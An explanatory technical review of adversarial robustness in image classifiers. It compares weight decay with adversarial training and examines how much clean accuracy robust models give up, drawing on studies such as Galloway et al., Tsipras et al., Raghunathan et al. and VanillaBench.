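Weight decay improved robustness in both networks, raising accuracy under attack by 35 points without batch normalisation and by 58 points with it, although the normalised network started much lower and ended more than 20 points behind. Galloway and colleagues argue that the loss-scaling mechanism persists to a lesser degree with batch normalisation because networks rarely normalise every layer. Their explanation fits this network, which normalised one of its two layers. But the experiment can't separate the effect of loss scaling from that of a higher effective learning rate, and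 it provides little evidence about deep networks with normalisation almost throughout.

Rescaling the weights in front of a normalisation layer, such as batch normalisation, can reduce the weight decay penalty without changing the function the network computes. It doesn't change the adversarial training penalty, which depends on how the loss responds to the input.

### Where the equivalence stops

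Replacing adversarial training with its first-order penalty is safe only while the loss is nearly linear across the whole perturbation set. For the earlier linear classifier, with a margin of 1.2, raising the radius to 0.4 lets the attack lower the margin by 1.4 and flip the prediction. The first-order formula gives a loss of 0.587, but the true worst-case loss is 0.798. Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten raises the margin to 12, where the logistic loss is almost flat, so the first-order loss falls to about 0.0001. The attack now lowers the margin by 14, to −2, and the true worst-case loss rises to 2.127.

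A developer who trained on the gradient penalty alone could therefore see the penalty fall to nearly zero while the model remained just as easy to fool. The same flatness also causes gradient-based attacks that use the cross-entropy loss to fail, as Croce and Hein found. PGD's repeated steps reduce the approximation error in a curved network, which is one reason to train on actual attacks. Any formula based on the gradient at the original image is often inaccurate at the radii that matter in practice.

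A weight penalty also does not protect equally against every kind of perturbation. Suppose two linear models classify CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, and both models have weights with an L2 norm of 1. Weight decay penalises them equally. One model puts all its weight on a single value and has an L1 norm of 1, while the other spreads its weight evenly and has an L1 norm of about 55. An L-infinity attack of radius 8/255 reduces the margin by 0.03 in the concentrated model and by 1.74 in the spread-out one. L-infinity adversarial training would therefore favour concentration, as Lasso does. But if a dead pixel changes one value by 1, the worst-case reduction in the margin is 1 for the concentrated model and only 0.018 for the spread-out one.

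## What did the 2018 comparison with weight decay find?

By 2018, most researchers working on attacks had given up on weight decay as a defence. According to Galloway and colleagues, these researchers relied on brief early tests, including a 2014 trial, that nobody had followed up.

### The 2014 trial of an L1 penalty

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained maxout networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training with FGSM at an L-infinity radius of 0.25 lowered the error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also tried an L1 penalty on the weights of the first layer. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training got stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed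 but brought no regularisation benefit.

Their explanation was that an L1 penalty overestimates what an adversary can do. In a linear model with two classes, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is exactly the most an adversary can reduce the margin. With ten classes, each class has its own weight vector, and the penalty adds up the damage from each class's worst perturbation, although a single perturbation usually can't be the worst for all of them. Hidden layers make the overestimate larger. The coefficient therefore has to be much smaller than the radius, and in this trial even a hundredth of the radius was too much.

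This is thin evidence against weight decay as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues report the penalised network's training error but not its error under attack, which a defence should reduce. They tested only an L1 penalty, and only on one layer. Galloway and colleagues add that the trial produced a single figure, that the network's depth was not stated, and that adversarial training may have been in use at the same time. Some later work ruled out strong weight decay in advance by requiring that a defence not seriously harm clean accuracy. Galloway and colleagues thought this harm should count as one criterion among several.

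### Threes against sevens

They began with another experiment from the 2014 paper, in which logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, learns to tell a 3 from a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that after ordinary training the classifier had 1.6% error on clean images and 99% error under FGSM at radius 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. FGSM finds the worst case for a linear model, so 99% is the exact robust error on those test images.

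Galloway and colleagues set the starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and then trained for 10,000 steps with an L2 penalty. Error under attack was 59%, and clean error was 4%. They considered a 40-point reduction in error under attack worth the extra 2.4 points of clean error. Most of that reduction came from the starting weights, which gave about 60% error under attack before any training. But weight decay can reach a similar result without these starting weights, as the fourth row of the table shows.

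| Linear model, 3 against 7 | Clean error | FGSM error, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (2014) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, untrained | 5.2% | about 60% |
| The same start, trained with L2 decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, strong L2 decay | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, strong L1 decay | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training, radius 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed the vulnerability to high dimension, because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. If that were the full explanation, no choice of linear weights would help much, so weight decay wouldn't either. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, tested this explanation by enlarging the digits to 200 × 200 pixels. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier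 on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the length of the images themselves, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

They blamed overfitting instead. Some directions in pixel space hardly vary across the data, and a classifier can tilt its boundary along them to fit a few odd training examples without changing its answer on the rest. The tilt brings the boundary close to everything. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that with two classes of equal size, the average signed distance from the training images to the boundary is

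$$\tfrac12\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2\,\cos\vartheta,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average images of the classes and $\vartheta$ is the angle between the weight vector and the line that joins them. With no tilt, the distance is as large as it can be. A tilt of 60 degrees halves it, and one of 85 degrees leaves 9% of it. Because weight decay scales the loss so that well-classified examples also count, a few outliers can no longer pull the boundary so far round.

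In the last row of the table, FGSM training reached the same clean error as L2 decay with about half the error under attack, so it was the better method on clean inputs and the perturbations used in training. The 59% error is also worse than that of a model that always answers "3", which is wrong on about half of the images under any attack. Both L2 models do worse than this at this radius.

Galloway and colleagues reply that error at one radius is not very informative on its own. They also argue that many of the attacked images are ambiguous to people, because the perturbation adds a faint image of an average 3 to a 7, or of an average 7 to a 3. Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed that people read such images without difficulty. Whether 59% counts as a failure depends on who is right, and neither paper reports a test with human readers.

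### Setting a few pixels

Adversarial training concentrated the linear model's weight on a small number of pixels. Galloway and colleagues exploited this with an attack that sets the pixels with the largest and smallest weights to 1, much as a faulty sensor might. The FGSM-trained model did no better than chance with about 20 of the 784 pixels set. The model trained with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both this attack and FGSM, and its accuracy declined slowly as either attack grew stronger.

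The choice of norm seems to have mattered more here than the choice between regularisation and adversarial training, as the dual-norm formula would lead us to expect. The model with no defence also withstood the pixel attack, so L2 decay preserved robustness that ordinary training already provided. Strong L1 decay produced the same sparse weights as FGSM training, with the same weakness. At its strongest, L1 decay beat FGSM training on the FGSM attack, with 25% error, but Galloway and colleagues distrusted that model for the same reason.

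The pixel test may also have been harder on the sparse models than on the L2-decayed model. Galloway and colleagues chose the pixel positions from the sparse models' weights, and they don't describe a similar search for the L2-decayed model's worst pixels. Changing those pixels would probably have done less damage than in the sparse models, because no single pixel matters much when the weights are spread out.

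Sparsity also appeared in a deep network. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, inspected the adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had released. In its first layer, 29 of the 32 filters were approximately zero, and each of the other three had a single nonzero element, so the layer only rescaled pixels and applied a threshold. Thresholding works well against L-infinity perturbations because it removes small changes. But adding the same constant to every pixel, like a change in background brightness, hurt this network more than it hurt an undefended one. Some of the constants they tried were larger than the training radius of 0.3.

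### A small network against a large one

On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues compared a four-layer network with 184,800 weights to the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues, which has 32 layers and about 250 times as many weights. The small network used L2 decay with $\lambda=0.001$ and no batch normalisation, so the argument about scaling the loss fully applies to it.

The title *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* is misleading for this experiment, because both networks appear to have been adversarially trained. Going by the description of the training, the small network was trained with the same seven-step PGD attack as the WideResNet for the last 200 of its 250 passes through the data, and the abstract also presents the small model as a combination of the two approaches. The small network also used weight decay and label smoothing, which lowers the training target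 for the correct class slightly below 100%, while the much larger WideResNet combined PGD training with a different recipe.

Under a 20-step L-infinity attack, the WideResNet was more accurate at every radius up to about 40/255, and the small network was more accurate beyond that. This crossover has little practical value, because at that radius both models get roughly 85% or more of attacked images wrong. The small network's accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at a radius of 16/255, and guessing would give 10%.

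The WideResNet did much worse when Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen values between positions in the image, treating the three colours separately. Their figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Accuracy, 26% of values swapped | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, PGD training and L2 decay | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| WideResNet, PGD training | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| WideResNet, ordinary training | 15.4% | 84.6% |

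People can still recognise the images at this level of damage, so the 31-point gap between the first two rows matters. No model had trained on swapped pixels. This is the paper's strongest result for the small network, though it doesn't show whether the weight decay, the network's size or some other part of the setup was responsible.

The last two rows compare networks of the same design, one with adversarial training and one without. Adversarial training doubled the accuracy on a perturbation it had never included, though it halved neither error. The advantage probably began at a much lower level of perturbation. The small network overtook the ordinary WideResNet when about 5% of values were swapped, but it overtook the adversarially trained one only at about 11%, so the adversarially trained WideResNet was already ahead of the ordinary one at 5%. In this experiment, at least, adversarial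 training did not increase error on the unseen perturbation.

Galloway and colleagues also used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes only a few input values. It computes how each input value affects each output, picks the pair of values that most favours a chosen wrong label, sets both to their maximum, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches the limit on changed values. They tried all nine wrong labels for each of ten images.

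| Values the attack may change | Success against WideResNet | Success against small network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 20% |
| 2% | 58% | 52% |
| 3% | 81% | 69% |
| 4% | 86% | 81% |
| 5% | 89% | 88% |

The small network did better in every row, but those results come from only ten images. Repeating the 1% test with 100 images gave rates of 28.4% and 26.9%, a difference of about 14 attacks in 900, which could easily be chance. Once the attack could change 5% of the values, it succeeded almost 90% of the time against both networks.

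The last comparison measured confidence on images that an attacker makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a network assigns a chosen class. Galloway and colleagues had earlier made images this way that still looked like noise but that the WideResNet classified with 100% confidence. The same procedure produced blurry but recognisable objects when applied to the small network with weight decay, which classified them with 41% to 81% confidence. Low confidence on meaningless images is useful in a system that refers uncertain cases to a person. However, weight decay need not be the reason for the lower confidence, because label smoothing directly discourages extreme confidence. The small network without decay was even less confident on the images generated for it, at 32% to 63%.

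### What weight decay itself contributed

To isolate the effect of weight decay, Galloway and colleagues trained the small network a second time without it, keeping the same design, PGD training and random seed. Under the 20-step attack, the version with decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate at radii below 16/255, and the largest gain was 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the version without decay was better. Decay also helped at every proportion of swapped values.

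This is a modest, useful gain, and most of it occurs at radii where the networks still work. However, it comes from adding weight decay to adversarial training, so it doesn't show what would happen if one replaced the other. Each version was also trained only once, so it's hard to know how much of a difference of a few points would remain with a different seed.

Galloway and colleagues go further in the abstract, claiming that weight decay "reduces all generalization errors". If this means error on new inputs, their own results contradict it. Clean error on threes and sevens rose from 1.6% to 4%, and robust error on CIFAR-10 rose at large radii. If it means the gap between training and test error, the claim is more plausible, because a model that underfits has a small gap, and they say that decay encourages underfitting in the worst case. But they don't report the training errors needed to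 check this.

Underfitting may also explain the gradual decline in accuracy that the paper counts in favour of regularised models. The paper reports that the worse a small network fitted clean images, the more gently its accuracy fell under PGD and the sooner it overtook the WideResNet. A gradual decline is good only if accuracy starts high enough, since a network that underfits so badly that it gives every image the same label has a flat accuracy of 10%.

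A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018), tested L2 weight decay without adversarial training, using a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers. Decay raised error on clean images from 6% to 10%, but performance fell more gradually as attacks grew stronger, including attacks that smoothly deform the image.

Galloway and colleagues measured performance by how many bits of information the predicted label carries about the true one, with a maximum of about 3.2 bits for these data. Unlike accuracy, this measure stays high when an attack turns every 5 into a 6, because anyone who knows the pattern can recover the right answer. When the attack pushed each digit towards the next, the largest loss was about 0.50 bits with decay and 0.75 without. The network with decay started at 2.50 bits and the other at 2.75,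 so by these rounded figures both fell to about 2.0. They count the smaller loss in favour of decay, but it reflects the lower starting point.

Weight decay alone did much better in the batch-normalisation experiments of Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), where it greatly improved the unnormalised network's accuracy under attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Both follow-ups share authors with the original paper, so they extend the finding to other data but aren't independent replications.

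### How much clean accuracy does the protection cost?

Galloway and colleagues do not state the clean accuracy of their small CIFAR-10 network, only that it was lower than the WideResNet's 87.3%. The network scored 63.1% in the swapping test with a quarter of each image's values scrambled. Scrambling should not help a classifier, so accuracy on intact images was presumably at least that high. That would put the clean error between 12.7% and 36.9%, a range wide enough to matter to a buyer.

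The omission matters because the main objection to weight decay was the loss of clean accuracy. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, his written summary of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) accepted that strong enough decay eventually makes a model robust, but said that it also makes clean accuracy relatively bad. He added that such claims depend on the problem. He attributed the robustness to the weights becoming small enough. That explanation is incomplete, because small weights alone don't move the decision boundary, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

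He did agree with part of the case against adversarial training. He said the best defences of the time directly optimised the error being measured and did not generalise beyond the perturbation set. He hoped indirect methods would generalise better, and listed label smoothing and a penalty on large outputs among the most promising. Galloway and colleagues regard weight decay as a close relative of that penalty, because both shrink a network's outputs.

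Goodfellow's lecture also suggests a way to decide whether a cost is too high: compare models on the mixture of clean and attacked inputs that they will meet in use. Applied to the linear models above, with $p$ for the share of attacked inputs, L2 decay beats ordinary training when

$$4(1-p)+59p \;<\; 1.6(1-p)+99p,$$

which holds once $p$ exceeds about 5.7%. For FGSM training, the threshold is about 3.3%. These figures assume that every attack is FGSM at radius 0.25, and an attacker who sets single pixels would reverse the order of the two defences.

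Tanay and Griffin found a case in which protection against adversarial changes did not reduce accuracy on clean images. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST for 50 passes and raised the L2 weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1, changing nothing else. Clean test error fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the training and test errors ended up about equal. They then took one image of each digit and altered it until the network confidently classified it as the next digit. The network with strong decay needed larger changes, and the changes looked more like parts of digits.

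Tanay and Griffin rescaled the outputs of both networks to give the same median confidence on test images. Strong weight decay makes a network less confident, so without rescaling, an attack that must reach a fixed confidence would need a larger perturbation even if the boundary had not moved. Their ten images illustrate the effect but don't give a robust error rate, so we don't know how many attacks the decay would stop.

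The coefficient of 0.1 that helped LeNet is not directly comparable with the 0.0025 that was too much for the maxout network, because they belong to different penalties. An L1 penalty of 0.0025 pulls every weight towards zero with a force of 0.0025. L2 decay pulls in proportion to the weight, so a coefficient of 0.1, as Tanay and Griffin apply it, pulls on a weight of 0.01 with a force of only 0.001. The L1 penalty in the 2014 trial was therefore the stronger of the two for weights smaller than 0.025, and it was strongest, relative to their size, on the smallest weights.

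The LeNet result is compatible with Goodfellow's objection. When Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on pairs of digits at 81 levels of regularisation, training error was lowest with weak regularisation, the average distance to the boundary was greatest with strong regularisation, and test error was lowest somewhere in between. More decay improves both clean error and robustness until clean error reaches its minimum, after which it improves robustness but increases clean error. LeNet with a decay of 0.0001 was overfitted, so more decay could improve both, while the models for threes and sevens were already past the minimum.

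Practitioners therefore have to measure, for each problem, how much robustness a network can gain before clean error starts to rise. Tanay and Griffin were not optimistic about large networks, because in their experience weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear. They couldn't say whether better tuning would fix this or it was a basic limit of the method.

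## What does adversarial training do to error on clean inputs?

Adversarial training usually raises clean error. Papers on robust models seldom show by how much, because most include no ordinarily trained model for comparison. VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) provides that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings.

### The cost across 186 models

How much adversarial training raises clean error depends on which ordinary model one compares with. Bunzel used the best model, the median model and the median of the ten best from the Papers with Code leaderboards, both with and without models that used extra training data. Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model available by the year the robust model appeared made little difference, because the CIFAR records date from 2019 and 2020.

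All of these comparisons mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. The remaining reference point comes closest to isolating adversarial training, because it is an ordinary model of the same architecture or, where no published figure exists, of a similar one. The last three columns show how many points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average.

| Ranking | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Against best ordinary model | Against matched architecture | Direct matches only |
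|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Losing a few points of accuracy can mean a large relative increase in mistakes. In the L2 ranking, the 3.5-point gap is a rise in clean error from about 4.7% to 8.2%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the L-infinity ranking (75.28% robust accuracy) is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model in clean accuracy, but it mislabels about thirteen times as many clean images (6.4% against 0.5%).

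The matched figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below that of its stand-in, a WideResNet-40-8. The stand-in's accuracy would then be 95.34%, the same figure Bunzel gives for that network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The direct matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten of them.

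Bunzel calls the gap in clean accuracy "universally negative", although three robust models beat their matched baselines, two by 0.40 and 0.39 points and the most robust L2 model by 0.17. None of these is good evidence that a model can become robust without losing clean accuracy. The two L2 models were compared with stand-ins that score 95.34%, but the WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0% on the same images and would beat both. The ImageNet model was compared with a direct match, but Bunzel used accuracies from an original training recipe when a better one was available. On the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking, the smallest gap is 0.11 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

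Stand-ins account for 94 of the 184 architecture matches, and the ordinary accuracies come from many publications with different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR L-infinity rankings also used extra data, which tends to lower clean error and so hides some of the increase caused by adversarial training. Some of the figure captions contradict the tables. The averages are good enough to show that adversarial training normally raises clean error by several points, but not to predict the increase for a particular network.

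### One network at several radii

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared networks that had the same architecture and data but were trained differently. For each attack radius, they trained one network entirely on PGD-attacked images and another on batches that were half clean and half attacked. The network trained without attacks had a clean error of 0.69% on MNIST and 7.80% on CIFAR-10.

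| Data and L-infinity radius | Clean error, half attacked | Clean error, all attacked | Robust error, half attacked | Robust error, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.57% | 0.64% | 4.71% | 4.95% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.78% | 1.01% | 9.21% | 7.14% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.83% | 2.63% | 10.49% | 10.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9.87% | 10.36% | 30.90% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 11.73% | 13.46% | 44.40% | 42.21% |
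| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 15.28% | 20.43% | 62.44% | 58.07% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, full adversarial training raised clean error by 12.6 points and lowered robust error by 41.9 points from the ordinary network's 100%. At a quarter of that radius, it raised clean error by 2.6 points. Mixing clean images into training at 8/255 lowered clean error by 5.2 points compared with full adversarial training but raised robust error by 4.4 points, so the trade-off remained. On MNIST at radius 0.1, networks trained with either full or mixed adversarial training made slightly fewer clean errors than the ordinary network, though the difference was at most 12 images in 10,000.

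### Newer models still pay

Clean accuracy has improved since the period that VanillaBench covers. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports a large vision transformer with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The model is almost as robust as the leader in Bunzel's survey and makes about a third fewer clean errors. On CIFAR-100, it reached 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy, compared with 75.22% clean accuracy for the WideResNet that had led the ranking.

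These clean accuracies are close to or above those of ordinary WideResNets, but adversarial training may still reduce clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues used a different architecture, 50 million images from a generative model and up to 10,000 passes through the data, and they didn't train an ordinary transformer the same way for comparison. The best ordinary models in Bunzel's survey still score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100.

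TRADES, a form of adversarial training, uses a coefficient $\beta$ to set the weight on robustness relative to clean accuracy. For one transformer trained this way, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31%. Setting the coefficient too high can therefore increase clean error without making the model more robust.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identify another avoidable part of the loss of clean accuracy. They selected the training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack could get misclassified at a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening them on the remaining images instead removed much of the robustness. They argue that full-strength perturbations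 of images near the decision boundary contain few patterns that carry over to new images, so fitting them complicates the boundary needlessly.

Their method weakens these perturbations and adds a penalty that makes the network's predictions change smoothly between two augmented copies of an image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% under PGD training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. Improving both is useful, but the gain in clean accuracy is small compared with the remaining gap of more than nine points to the 93.02% that Bunzel reports for an ordinary ResNet-18.

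### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of the added error on clean inputs may be unavoidable, and they construct a classification problem in which it provably is. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

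With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51.6% of the time. But averaging all the weak features reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, a quarter of the mean, so the sign of the average is correct more than 99.99% of the time. An accurate classifier should therefore rely on the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.08$. Subtracting $0.08y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, the mean it would have under the opposite label. Their average then almost always gives the wrong label. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

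No classifier can combine the two advantages. On clean data the strong feature and the weak average disagree 5% of the time, and the average is then right. Under attack they disagree 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The two situations produce inputs that look the same, so a classifier has to treat them alike. If it follows the weak average in a share $q$ of disagreements, then, treating the clean average as always correct,

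$$\text{clean accuracy}=0.95+0.05q, \qquad \text{robust accuracy}=0.95(1-q).$$

Tsipras and colleagues prove that when a strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier's robust accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times its clean error. If $p = 0.95$, each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can then have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much training data it had.

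An ordinary weight penalty doesn't make the classifier robust in this problem. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a linear support vector machine, which penalises small margins and adds an L2 penalty on the weights. Because the weak features are interchangeable, the L2 penalty is smallest when weight is spread equally across them, which also best averages out their noise. The resulting classifier has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Under L-infinity adversarial training, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract $2\eta$, so the best weight is zero. The classifier then uses only the strong feature, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

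Real images may contain such features. In an experiment with MNIST fives and sevens, the robust linear classifier put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, while the ordinary one used them. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier by ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Discarding weak features beforehand therefore has some of the same effect as adversarial training, though a deep network's features are much harder to list and rank than a linear model's pixels.

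### When the robust function is harder to learn

The construction questionably assumes that an attacker can remove information needed for 99% accuracy, whereas perturbations of 8/255 in a photograph are supposed to leave its content recognisable. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, object that, if so, a classifier with optimal clean accuracy and high robust accuracy should exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. On this view, people's ability to recognise perturbed images shows that robust classification is possible, but not that it can match a machine's best clean accuracy.

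Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that their CIFAR-10 networks were flexible enough to fit all the training images, clean and attacked. Ordinary and adversarial training both reached 100% accuracy on clean training images, and adversarial training also reached 100% on attacked ones. On clean test images, ordinary training reached 95.2% and adversarial training 87.3%, so adversarial training raised the clean generalisation gap from 4.8 to 12.7 points. Very strong weight decay, by contrast, raises training error as well as test error.

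To show how this can happen, they built a regression problem in which the correct function looks like a staircase, flat around each whole number and rising between them. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input itself. A small share of inputs lie slightly to one side of a whole number, and their correct output is that whole number. Accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this problem, because a small perturbation never changes the correct output.

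When the function to be learned is a staircase and there are few training examples, ordinary training finds a straight line through all the whole-number points. The line ignores the flat steps but is almost right, because test inputs rarely fall on the edges of the steps. Adversarial training has to fit each training point and its perturbed neighbours at the same height, so it produces steps around the points it has seen. The curve joining these steps extends badly to parts of the staircase that the training set doesn't cover. With enough data, both methods have low error, and the robust curve is better because it has also learned the correct outputs on the rare edges.

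In this experiment, Raghunathan and colleagues fitted curves with a smoothness penalty and, at each sample size, chose the penalty separately for each method to give the lowest clean test error. Tuning an ordinary penalty well therefore did not remove the increase in clean error from adversarial training. The training problem was also convex, so an optimiser stuck in a poor solution can't explain the result.

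*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear example to show why correct additional data can increase error. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with outcome 1. Many weight vectors fit this input exactly, and the one with the smallest L2 norm is (0, 0, 1). A second input, (1, 1, 0), also with its correct outcome of 1, stands in for the perturbed copies that adversarial training supplies. Adding it changes the smallest-norm exact fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1).

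The extra example halved the mistake in the first weight but introduced one in the second, which had been correct. The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies. If the inputs are uncorrelated and average zero, and the first two each have variance 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second instead has variance 5, the error rises from 1 to $0.25+5\times0.25=1.5$. The error can rise because the minimum-norm rule treats all weights equally, while a mistake in a weight adds more to test error when its input varies more.

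This rule is also the limit of ridge regression as its penalty approaches zero, so an ordinary preference for small weights can contribute to the increase in clean error under adversarial training. The 2020 paper proves that when the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, adding correct data never raises the error of the minimum-norm fit. Images don't meet these conditions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and broad patterns vary much more than fine ones.

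### More data can shrink the cost or reveal it

The two explanations differ on whether more training data can remove the extra error on clean inputs. If an attacker can reverse features that the best classifier needs, the extra error persists even with unlimited data, but if the robust function is merely harder to learn, the extra error should eventually vanish.

The CIFAR-10 results from Raghunathan and colleagues support the second explanation, at least for small perturbations. They trained networks on amounts of data ranging from one fortieth of the dataset to all of it, at radii from 1/255 to 4/255, and the difference in clean error shrank as the sample grew. They infer that the difference would disappear with enough images, but this is an extrapolation, and their largest radius is half the one RobustBench uses.

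Tsipras and colleagues appear to have found the reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training helped or did little harm with few examples, and became a disadvantage as the training set grew. Part of the disagreement is about MNIST. There, the 2019 staircase paper found that adversarial training at radius 0.3 lowered clean error, most of all with few examples, and that adversarial and ordinary training converged to the same small error with more data. Its explanation is that the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Tsipras and colleagues had not finished converging. Changing the scale of the random starting weights fixed this for adversarial training and made no difference to ordinary training. If this explanation is right, the jump to 2.63% clean error at radius 0.3 in the table of radii reflects poor optimisation more than an unavoidable effect of adversarial training.

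The CIFAR-10 results may differ because the training sets differed in size. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that with about 100 training images, the robust network could be slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. They also cite a 2020 theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues. In that analysis, as the training set grows, the disadvantage of robust training under a weak adversary first increases and then shrinks to nothing, while under a strong adversary it never disappears. Adversarial training that helps on a small pilot dataset may therefore not help on the full one.

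The staircase example suggests a way to get the benefit of more data without the expense of more labels. An ordinary model trained on a few labelled inputs can label new ones fairly accurately, and robust self-training uses these labels for adversarial training. The 2020 paper proves that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model's clean error is never higher than that of the ordinary model that supplied the labels, and its robust error equals its clean error. For CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs and measured robust error with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

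| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra unlabelled images | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 4.8% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial, PGD | No | 12.7% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 3.6% | 99.7% |
| Robust self-training, PGD | Yes | 8.2% | 41.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 10.3% | 36.9% |

The half a million extra images lowered the clean error of PGD training by 4.5 points, to 8.2%. Ordinary training with the same images had an error of 3.6%. The gap between the two methods therefore fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, which supports the view that much of it comes from limited data, though the extra images didn't eliminate it.

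Generated images have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a smaller vision transformer on only real CIFAR-10 images, its clean accuracy was 77.16%. Clean accuracy rose to 88.89% when 10% of the images were generated, and to 94.40% when 90% were. Robust accuracy under PGD also rose, from 56.85% to 73.77%. However, vision transformers need a lot of data under any kind of training, so the improvement may be only partly specific to adversarial training.

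### Cases where clean error falls

If every step in the staircase problem has height zero, the correct function is constant and a robust fit is no more complex than an ordinary one. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training then had lower clean error than ordinary training at every sample size they tried. It acted much as a regulariser should, because fitting the same outcome at a point and at its neighbours made the curve less sensitive to noise in that outcome. Without noise, the advantage disappeared.

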